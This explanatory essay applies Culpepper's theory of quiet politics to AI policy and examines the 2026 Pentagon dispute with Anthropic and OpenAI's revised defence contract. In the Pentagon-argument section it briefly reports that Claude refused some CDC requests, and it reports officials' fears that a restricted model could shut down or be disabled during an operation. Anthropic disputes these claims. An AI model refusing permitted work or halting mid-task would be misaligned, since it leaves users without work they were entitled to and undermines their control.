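# When public attention constrains deals between AI firms and governments

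## The theory of quiet politics and how much voters care about AI

AI companies settle many questions directly with the governments that buy, host and regulate AI. For example, a defence ministry and a developer agree on how the armed forces may use a model, or a county offers a tax break to a data centre builder. Officials and engineers decide which models a government laboratory may test before release, and lobbyists help draft the clauses that determine which companies a law covers. Few voters follow any of this while it happens. But some of the terms affect safety, and political scientists have a fairly well developed theory of when public attention can change them.

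In quiet politics, officials make decisions with little public attention, and organised insiders, usually businesses, have the most influence. In noisy politics, many voters are watching, so a politician who sides with business risks losing votes. The distinction comes from Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at the University of Oxford, whose book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argued that firms mostly get the rules they want until the public starts to care, and often lose after that. For AI, this implies that public attention should push the terms of a deal away from what the company and the officials would have chosen alone.

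### Takeover rules in four countries

Culpepper tested the idea on the rules for hostile takeovers, which hardly any voter thinks about. In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys a company against the wishes of its managers. They may well lose their jobs, so they care a great deal about the rules. The book compares France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, whose rules came out quite differently. Culpepper reconstructed the decisions step by step, partly from interviews with people who took part, and rejected differences in governing parties or in coalitions of interests as the explanation. Managers of big companies got the rules they preferred in all four countries, often over strong political opposition, according to a passage of the book reproduced in a review titled *Quiet politics*. The rules differed because managers in the four countries wanted different things.

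Low salience let the managers win. Culpepper defines the salience of an issue as its importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues. A person can therefore have a firm opinion about takeovers, or about AI, and still never let it decide a vote. When salience is low, a minister gains little by mastering the subject and risks little by leaving it to the people who know it. Governments also want a healthy business climate and need firms to tell them what that requires, so the arrangement suits both sides. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote Culpepper's summary of his theory, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

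When the public is paying little attention, firms get most of their influence from strong lobbying and from the deference that legislators and reporters show to managers' expertise. Officials mostly do not know how the companies run, so they ask managers, who get to frame the problems they explain. Firms then take seats on the working groups that write the rules.

In the Netherlands, for example, the Peters Committee, led by a former chief executive, set out in 1997 to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. The association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had seats on it, but the unions did not. The committee made forty recommendations, which Dutch companies essentially ignored. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but in Culpepper's reading the managers got what they wanted most, which was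 to keep their defences against takeovers.

The committee also illustrates the book's other dimension, whether rules are formal (such as statutes) or informal (codes and bargains that the parties uphold themselves). Combining formality with salience gives four situations.

| | Formal rules | Informal rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Few voters care** | Officials and legislators work out the text with the firms that it covers | Firms write and police their own code, as in the Peters Committee |
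| **Many voters care** | Parties and voters fight it out in parliament or at the ballot, as over Swiss executive pay | Employers and unions bargain while their members and the press look on, as in Denmark in 2012 |

The Swiss and Danish entries come from later research that Morgan and Ibsen summarise. When the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the Swiss learned how well its managers had paid themselves. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat" salaries in 2006, and 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013 despite opposition from business. In Denmark, employers and union leaders tried to settle labour questions between themselves. Union members rebelled after the media and opponents inside the unions pointed out who would lose.

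Once an issue draws public attention, the managers' advantages shrink. Conflicts of interest at accounting firms attracted little interest before the energy company Enron collapsed. Afterwards, parties and legislators saw that they could win votes on the issue, business reporters found the details worth learning, and managers became one of many groups trying to influence policy, though still a vocal and well-funded one.

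This puts Culpepper between two camps. Torben Iversen and David Soskice hold that decisive voters, rather than business lobbies, set the course of economic policy in advanced democracies. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson hold that the wealthy overwhelm democratic government and then use it to grow richer. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepts that resources are badly unequal but denies that they decide every dispute. The public has limited attention, so it can discipline politicians on only a few issues at once, but those with less money can win on the issues that make the news. The argument therefore depends heavily on the press, and Culpepper concedes that it works only where people have access to the same news.

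### What later research changed

The book drew mainly on the mid-2000s, a calm period when the large parties were close to the centre. Politics then became much louder in many countries, and in 2021 the journal *Politics & Society* devoted an issue to how well the theory had held up. Much of the theory survived, with amendments.

People make subjects salient; none is inherently so. In March 2014 the pollster YouGov asked British adults for their top three concerns at the next election, and 13% mentioned Europe. Within a few years Brexit dominated British politics, and neither ministers nor business groups could move it back out of public view by pointing out how technical the withdrawal treaty was. Morgan and Ibsen write that salience rises because of scandals, economic crises, and people who lost out from a quiet deal and have good reason to complain publicly. Technical subjects can become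 salient too, though they are less likely to.

Another amendment to the theory is that business can still win after an issue attracts public attention. Political scientists distinguish instrumental power, which a firm gets by acting (lobbying, donating, sending experts), from structural power, which it has because the government depends on its investment, jobs or technology. A firm may not need to do anything to use structural power. Swiss business groups warned that investment would leave if inheritance tax rose, and so defeated a popular initiative to raise it. German banks won looser capital requirements through a public campaign that persuaded other businesses and unions that small firms would otherwise struggle to borrow. British companies tried a similar approach before the 2016 referendum on the European Union, but their opponents dismissed their warnings as "Project Fear". Business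 therefore loses many public fights but by no means all of them, and a threat to withdraw investment works only if the public believes it and cares about the loss.

The most interesting evidence on structural power comes from Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan, who compared Ireland and Hungary. Both countries had built their growth on foreign investors, mainly American technology companies in Ireland and German carmakers in Hungary, and both went through the financial crisis and years of angry politics. Irish governments kept the tax policies that the technology firms relied on and continued to defend those firms in European negotiations. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán took office in 2010 as a nationalist and spoke loudly about culture and immigration, while the multinational manufacturers continued to tell the government quietly what they needed. But his government imposed punishing taxes on foreign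 banks and campaigned to bring finance back into national hands. As Culpepper remarks, the Bavarian bank Bayerische Landesbank and BMW were in very different situations in Hungary, though both are big German companies. The government protected the particular firms on which the country's growth depended.

This is a serious complication for AI, because a government that relies on a developer's models or a company's data centres may protect that relationship however intense the public debate becomes. It may even use an intense debate about something else as cover. But companies also depend on governments, and each side depends less on the other when it has more alternatives. Culpepper notes that large firms now tend to act individually rather than through associations, which lets governments play them off against one another. When British banks faced structural reform after the financial crisis,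 they stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own.

Christian Ibsen, Christoph Ellersgaard and Anton Larsen found that strong unions in Denmark, like businesses, do well when bargaining gets little public attention, as long as union members do not revolt. A deal that the public does not notice may thus serve several organised groups and still leave out people whom none of them represents.

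### How a scandal creates an opening

If people make salience, the next thing to explain is how. Culpepper and Taeku Lee of Harvard University give one answer in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), a book on corporate scandals that draws on nearly 70,000 survey respondents in six countries, some of them in experiments. The two authors laid out the mechanism for Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*

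They start from the political scientist V. O. Key's distinction between three kinds of public opinion: opinion that shows up in ordinary polls, the opinion of activists and interest groups, and latent opinion, which people hold but do not act on until an event prompts them to. Politicians know roughly what to expect from the first two. Latent opinion makes governments nervous because nobody can say in advance how much of it there is.

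A scandal turns scattered discontent into visible anger in stages. Someone reveals that a company has done wrong, and the press keeps reporting it for long enough that people know that others know too. A complicated issue becomes a simple question, such as whether a bank may cheat its clients. To turn the anger into law, someone must already have a reform prepared and push it through while politicians are afraid of the public. Political scientists call such a person a policy entrepreneur, and the successful ones in the book are above all stubborn. They work both inside government, like Margrethe Vestager, the European Union's former competition commissioner, and outside it, like the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems.

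The authors' best-documented example is the 2010 hearings on Goldman Sachs. The financial crisis had made Americans furious with banks, but by then the anger had lost some of its focus, and Republican senators, who were in the minority, were using a filibuster to block a vote on the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill. Senator Carl Levin chaired the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which could compel companies to hand over documents, and he demanded Goldman's emails. The bank handed over about two million. According to Culpepper, it believed no one would read them.

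Levin's staff did read them, and found employees calling Timberwolf, a security that bundled subprime debt, a "shitty deal". Goldman was selling such products to clients while getting rid of its own subprime holdings, because it expected the market to fall. The bank saw its clients as adults making their own decisions, but most people watching television saw a bank fleecing its customers. Levin asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, how it felt to hear that employees had written this, and Viniar replied that it was very unfortunate to have put it in an email. Within days, Republican opposition to the bill collapsed. The senators still thought it interfered too much with markets, but they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on air. Dodd-Frank passed, with tougher limits on banks' trading for their own account, a subject Levin had also worked on.

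The hearings did not cause all of Dodd-Frank, since the bill was already before the Senate and the crisis had put reform on the agenda. But the email scandal still had a large effect, because it ended the filibuster and probably led to the harder line on trading.

Some of the reform also did not last. Congress had exempted community banks from the start to get the law passed. In 2018, during Donald Trump's first presidency, the government freed a further group of smaller banks from some of the requirements. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. Culpepper expects this sort of erosion after any scandal, and told Gultasli, in *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, that scandals are "temporary punctuations within a broader equilibrium of business dominance".

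Reformers can slow the erosion if they plan for it. Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, had a privacy measure ready for the state ballot when news broke in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users. California's legislators hurried to pass their own law because it would be easier to amend later than a voter initiative. Technology companies then tried to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart put a new measure on the ballot, more than fifty pages long, that allowed later amendments to strengthen the rules but not to weaken them. It passed with about 56% of the vote. The companies then sought milder laws in other states, beginning with Virginia, to stop California's from becoming the national standard.

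Scandals also don't always increase public demand for regulation. They seem to do so only when people have not already taken their party's side on the issue and both sides hear the same story. In 2015 reporters revealed that scientists at the oil company Exxon had modelled global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company claimed in its lobbying that the science was uncertain. Climate change was by then about the most partisan subject in American politics. In a survey experiment, reading about Exxon did not make Republicans want more regulation, although it did make British, French and German readers want more. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Americans of both parties agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed fraud. But left-leaning media blamed a lack of regulation while right-leaning media blamed Bankman-Fried himself, and their audiences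 drew different lessons.

AI may still meet the first condition. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy in July 2026. But this could also be because many had never heard what either party proposed, in which case the parties could still divide them later.

Lee told Grossmann that the average effect of corporate scandals on policy might be small, and not even clearly positive. The book focuses on the exceptions and what made them possible. The Goldman Sachs and Cambridge Analytica cases therefore show that a scandal can affect policy, but they are not a sound basis for predicting the effect of the next one.

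### Where AI stood with voters in 2026

Culpepper counts AI among the subjects on which governments have failed to deliver what people want. He told Gultasli that large majorities favour regulation but that meaningful regulation has not emerged. Polls support the claim about public opinion. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 91% of American adults considered guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that in October 64% thought AI was moving too fast. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published by Gallup in May, reports that seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their own area, with 48% of all adults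 strongly opposed.

Respondents sacrifice nothing by giving answers like these. The answers measure what people think once a pollster has raised the subject, which is close to latent opinion but very different from salience. Pollsters measure salience in three main ways.

Pollsters can ask an open question, as Gallup (2026) does when it asks for the most important problem facing the country. AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre, let people list up to five problems for the government to work on. Pollsters can also make people choose a single top issue, as in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange (2026) reported in *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* on the day of the November vote. Or they can ask people to rate each issue separately, so a respondent can call every one important. Gallup did this in its October survey, and the economy, health care and the war with Iran came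 out on top, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives the same order and puts the economy and health care at 50% each.

| What people had to do | Poll | AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most important problem | Gallup, July 2026 | Under 1% (computers and technology in general) | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
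| List up to five problems | AP-NORC, December 2025 | Outside the top ten, which ended at 13% | Immigration, 44% |
| Choose one top issue | Reuters/Ipsos, October to November 2026, in Lange | Outside the top three | Cost of living, 48% |
| Rate issues as "extremely important" | Gallup, October 2026, in EconoTimes | Data-centre construction, 30% | Economy and health care, 50% each, in Khatib |
| Say which issues are among the most important | AP-NORC, October 2026, in EconoTimes | AI, 35% | Economy, 85% |

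Depending on the polling method, AI either barely registers as a concern or is a major concern for about a third of the electorate. The Reuters/Ipsos poll shows this most clearly, because the same people answered both types of question over the same five days. About 42% of registered voters said that limiting the construction of data centres was very important or the most important issue. But when they had to pick the one issue that would decide their vote, 87% chose the cost of living, democratic norms or immigration, leaving about 13% for everything else, including data centres.

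Even small changes in wording affect the ratings. Hartig (2026) reports in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84% of registered voters in October called the economy "very important" to their vote, compared with Khatib's figure of 50% for "extremely important". The difference between AI's 35% in one survey and 30% in another therefore can't be read as a trend. Views on data centres are also a poor proxy for views on AI as a whole, because someone who worries about electricity bills or noise from a data centre may have no view on what the models can do.

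Culpepper's definition is comparative, so the open questions and the forced choice match it most closely. By those measures, AI had low salience in national politics in 2026. But the open question sets a high bar. In Gallup's July figures, abortion stood at 1%, the environment and climate change together at 1%, and guns below that, yet American politics is not quiet on abortion or guns. An issue can rank low with the average voter and still decide the votes of a minority, or of one county. The November 2026 ballot measures on data centres are an example. The British figures on Europe in 2014 are also a reason not to treat a low number as permanent.

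Politicians' beliefs about voters may matter as much as voters' own feelings, since voters can influence a government only if it thinks they are paying attention. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% chose AI or data centres, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Members of Congress who heard this from their staff had little electoral reason that spring to oppose an AI company over the details of a bill. Americans therefore went into the autumn with strong opinions about AI, but there was little sign that these opinions would decide many votes, and congressional staff did not expect them to. This is roughly the situation that Culpepper and Lee describe before a scandal.

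### Four questions for every case

The theory is loose enough that one can read almost any episode as support for it. If a firm loses, the public was watching; if it wins, the public was not watching closely enough. To guard against that, it helps to put the same questions to every deal:

- Did public attention come before the terms changed?
- Did the terms move away from what the company and the government wanted?
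- Is the change binding, meaning that someone outside the firm can enforce it?
- Which risk did the change reduce?

Establishing what the parties wanted is difficult and requires evidence from before the controversy, such as drafts, lobbying papers and earlier contracts. The Peters Committee looked like a defeat for self-regulation but gave managers what they wanted. A company facing public criticism may likewise "concede" something it had already planned or doesn't mind giving up. The government's aims matter too, because in many AI deals officials have as much to hide from voters as the firm does.

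Contract clauses and statutes are binding, unlike pledges. Forty recommendations that companies are free to ignore are worth little, however many newspapers reported them. Some binding changes are also harder to undo than others. Congress trimmed Dodd-Frank eight years after passing it, whereas Mactaggart's text deliberately made trimming difficult.

Measures to reduce AI risk fall into two broad groups. Frontier safety covers severe harm from the most capable models, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Social protection covers other harms, including surveillance, sexual deepfakes, higher electricity bills and lost income. Public anger could lead to much more social protection without improving frontier safety. The polls make this quite plausible, because much of the concern they measure is about data centers.

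Even when public attention comes before a change in terms, it may not have caused the change. A dangerous incident can alarm the public and separately persuade insiders that their old terms were unwise, in which case they would have changed them without public attention. A dispute among insiders can also both change the terms and make the news. Sometimes the reform would have happened anyway. The European Union's privacy law was already in the European Parliament in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how closely technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence. According to Culpepper, lobbyists had been adding loopholes to the law until then, so the scandal better explains why the law was strong than why it exists.

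Looking only at the order of events can also lead someone to miss the public's influence. California's legislators passed their 2018 privacy law before Mactaggart's ballot measure went to a vote, because they expected it to win. Similarly, a company that expects a public backlash can soften its terms before any news coverage.

Comparing cases gives better evidence. The Cambridge Analytica revelations reached Brussels, Sacramento and Washington in the same year. New rules followed in Brussels and Sacramento, where someone had a reform to push and a way to get it passed, but little came of the revelations in Congress. The evidence is also stronger when people reverse their position quickly without having changed their minds. The Republican senators gave way within days while still disliking the bill, which is hard to explain without the media coverage.

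## The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, won a one-year contract worth up to $200 million to supply AI models to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The next month Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got a two-year agreement also worth up to $200 million. OpenAI expected officials to use its models for work such as data analysis and cybersecurity. Few people outside the industry had a reason to look at the terms. Reports of Anthropic's concerns about its agreement emerged only in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

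The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out a mostly undisputed history of the government's use of Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written rules, because Anthropic could not directly see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means to stop it. Officials don't seem to have minded the limits. While they were in force, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

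As Culpepper would expect, Anthropic got the terms it wanted in this quiet phase, but those terms restricted its own customer. The private deal therefore gave the public a safeguard, which lasted until officials stopped accepting it.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft clauses by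 email. Lin found these exchanges consistently respectful.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The dispute then became public. Amodei published a long essay that called for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Reporters used unnamed sources to describe both sides' positions, and quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

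Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he wanted the company to agree to all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 26 February Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

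At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told every firm that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with it, including activity unrelated to defence. Congress had created the power to designate supply-chain risks in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. The Pentagon's early instructions described these saboteurs as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

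The negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems on the evening of 27 February. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed Anthropic's stand hours earlier. OpenAI explained the agreement the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies, had asked officials to offer every developer the same terms, and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

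### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth objected less to the content of Anthropic's limits than to a supplier setting them. Congress and the President decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can replace both, whereas Amodei is unelected. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* puts the argument well. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

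Officials also worried about whether they could rely on Claude. In 2025 it had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael concluded that the company might disable its software when the military needed it. At a hearing in July, government lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

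Anthropic had answers to most of this. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the company helped fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation. Anthropic also gave the court evidence that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

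The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else. Amodei more or less accepted this, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It is a much weaker reason to tell defence contractors to cut unrelated ties with Anthropic. The argument also relies heavily on the word "lawful". Elected officials write the law, but they have left large gaps in it, and the Pentagon writes some of the policies that fill them.

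### How large the backlash was

Many ChatGPT users were angry about OpenAI's deal, and some joined a boycott called QuitGPT. The best numbers are in *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often than the day before. From then until 3 March, the daily uninstall rate averaged three times that of the previous thirty days.

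Press coverage made the rise in uninstalls sound more dramatic than it was. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) compared the 295% increase with a normal "daily churn" of 9%, but Sensor Tower's 9% appears to be the usual change in uninstalls from one day to the next. An app that lost 9% of its users each day would lose nearly all of them within two months. We can't work out from these percentages how many people left without knowing the number of uninstalls on a normal day. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide despite the protest, though ContentGrip is a marketing site and not the strongest source.

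Anthropic's gains are easier to see. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing Sensor Tower data, reported that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States that Saturday and the most popular across all phones on Monday. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% on the Saturday. These figures don't cover cancelled subscriptions or lost business customers, which would have mattered more to OpenAI's income.

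OpenAI's own staff objected too. Many signed an open letter in support of Anthropic, and the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X that he did not think "this deal was worth it", according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Townhall (2026) counted almost 500 signatories, but that total includes Google staff.

### What OpenAI changed

On Saturday, OpenAI defended its contract by saying it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. On Monday 2 March, it announced additions to the contract.

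| Subject | Wording published on 28 February | Additions announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional use for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Data that companies sell | No mention | The Department "understands" the limit to include "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
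| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence work must comply with a list of existing laws and directives | The Department "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The models may not direct weapons independently where law or policy requires human control | No change |

The mention of commercial data is the most important addition. American agencies can lawfully buy people's location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers. Each item may reveal little, but an AI model can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life, and can do so for millions of people. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that current law does not prohibit this. Axios, in *Scoop*, noted that the original contract named only "private information", which would have left purchased data available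 for analysis.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies also goes further than OpenAI's earlier statements. Over the weekend, one of its researchers, Noam Brown, had relayed an assurance that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of federal law that generally governs covert intelligence. But the Defense Intelligence Agency also works under Title 10, which governs military operations, so the assurance did not exclude all of its work. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, then said that the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could not use the service without a separate change to the contract. The exclusion would be more credible if OpenAI had published the clause that contains it. Its announcement quotes new language on surveillance but only describes the Department's promise about the agencies.

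Lawyers disagreed about how much the new wording achieves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said it was significantly better on surveillance but did not address autonomous weapons. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, also thought it better than the old text, but said the word "intentionally" left the government a large loophole. Her concern has a precedent in surveillance law, which forbids the NSA to target Americans intentionally but still lets it collect a great many of their messages while targeting foreigners, then keep and search them.

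The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" creates a different problem. OpenAI reads the clause as a ban on domestic surveillance, but a government lawyer could read it as a ban only on surveillance that is already illegal. In that case it adds nothing to existing law and doesn't address the critics' worry, which was lawful surveillance. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, noted that the sentence on commercial data records what the Department "understands" and does not prohibit anything outright. He also thought that "tracking" and "monitoring" might imply continuous activity. If so, an analyst could still ask a model for the names of everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip.

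OpenAI defends its contract by saying that it does not rely on the wording alone. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them, and has employees with security clearances working alongside the military. It says this lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon respects the limits. If so, OpenAI has an advantage over Anthropic, which had no comparable view of what the military did.

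The company also says that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if officials later relax them. The published text supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites the weapons directive by date, but on surveillance it refers only to "applicable DoD directives".

It is unclear whether anyone signed the amendment. On 2 March OpenAI wrote as if the language were already part of the agreement, but Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the language and had not formally signed it. Neither side has since published a signed text. Some employees and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract. Such a review would have settled this and several other doubts.

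Even a signed amendment would be difficult to enforce. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman doubts it would be that simple, because federal contractors generally cannot end a contract when the government breaches it. No one else is in a position to enforce the terms. A person whose data the military analysed would not be a party to the contract and, because the systems are classified, would probably never find out. Enforcement therefore depends on a company holding the government, its own customer, to the terms, whereas public authorities enforce most rules on business.

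### Two courts on the blacklisting

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to pause one of them. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against the military's need to secure AI during an active conflict.

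On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on the other designation, made under the 2010 law. By then the government had retreated from its claim that the company could reach into deployed models through a back door, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael had explained why in a memorandum dated 2 March, complaining that the company had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic for what it said in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that they had denied the company a hearing and had not met the law's conditions. Her court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, struck down the designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. Lin made clear that the Pentagon could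 still choose whichever supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader procurement law from 2018. The most detailed summary is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny the user some function, whatever the motive. Anthropic has no remote switch, but the majority reasoned that it shapes each new version of Claude in training and that the military will always need new versions. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model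 shutting down and ruining an important operation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which appears in the statute alongside words like "sabotage", requires deception. She also thought the law was not meant to cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

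The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts also considered different speech. Lin examined Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, while the majority examined the company's support for regulation. In practice, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies and to contractors for non-defence work, but it remains excluded from the Pentagon's own systems.

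On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also step in. A defence bill before it in July would have barred officials from designating an American company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms (*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, 2026).

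The Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by September, without waiting for the courts, Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Military users switched to ChatGPT and to Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. The terms that xAI and other suppliers accepted are not public, but they presumably agreed to any lawful use, since Hegseth's January instruction covers every AI contract. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the company's concerns.

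### What the attention changed

The order of events at OpenAI fits the theory. The company published its contract wording on Saturday, people criticized it over the weekend, and the wording changed on Monday. The change also went beyond what either side had planned. OpenAI had just called the original contract sufficient, and the Pentagon had reportedly resisted similar guarantees on surveillance in its talks with Anthropic, which collapsed partly for that reason.

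It is less clear that the Pentagon gave up anything it wanted. One official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Officials may have made a real concession because they had just banned one supplier and needed to keep its replacement, or they may have agreed because the wording would barely restrict them. The loose drafting suggests the second explanation. But the mention of commercial data is specific, and an official who ignored it would have trouble claiming a misunderstanding.

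Altman blamed haste, writing that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Lawyers had found a real gap in the text, and a careful company might have fixed it even if no one had protested. Brown gave a similar account in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, saying that the original language had left legitimate questions unanswered. This explains why OpenAI changed the sentences on surveillance but not the one on weapons, although its critics objected to both. It doesn't explain why OpenAI acted so quickly, since a company that only wanted to tidy a contract could have taken a month.

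Pressure from staff better explains how quickly OpenAI amended the contract. Altman first wrote his account of the amendment as a message to employees before posting it publicly. OpenAI's researchers are hard to replace, and Anthropic, the rival they were defending, would have been glad to hire them. Customers may have mattered as well, since they could quickly switch to Claude. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* credits both groups. Their effects cannot be separated, because employees, users and lawyers all complained over the same three days. Competition strengthened both kinds of pressure, because staff and users would not have had such an obvious alternative if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

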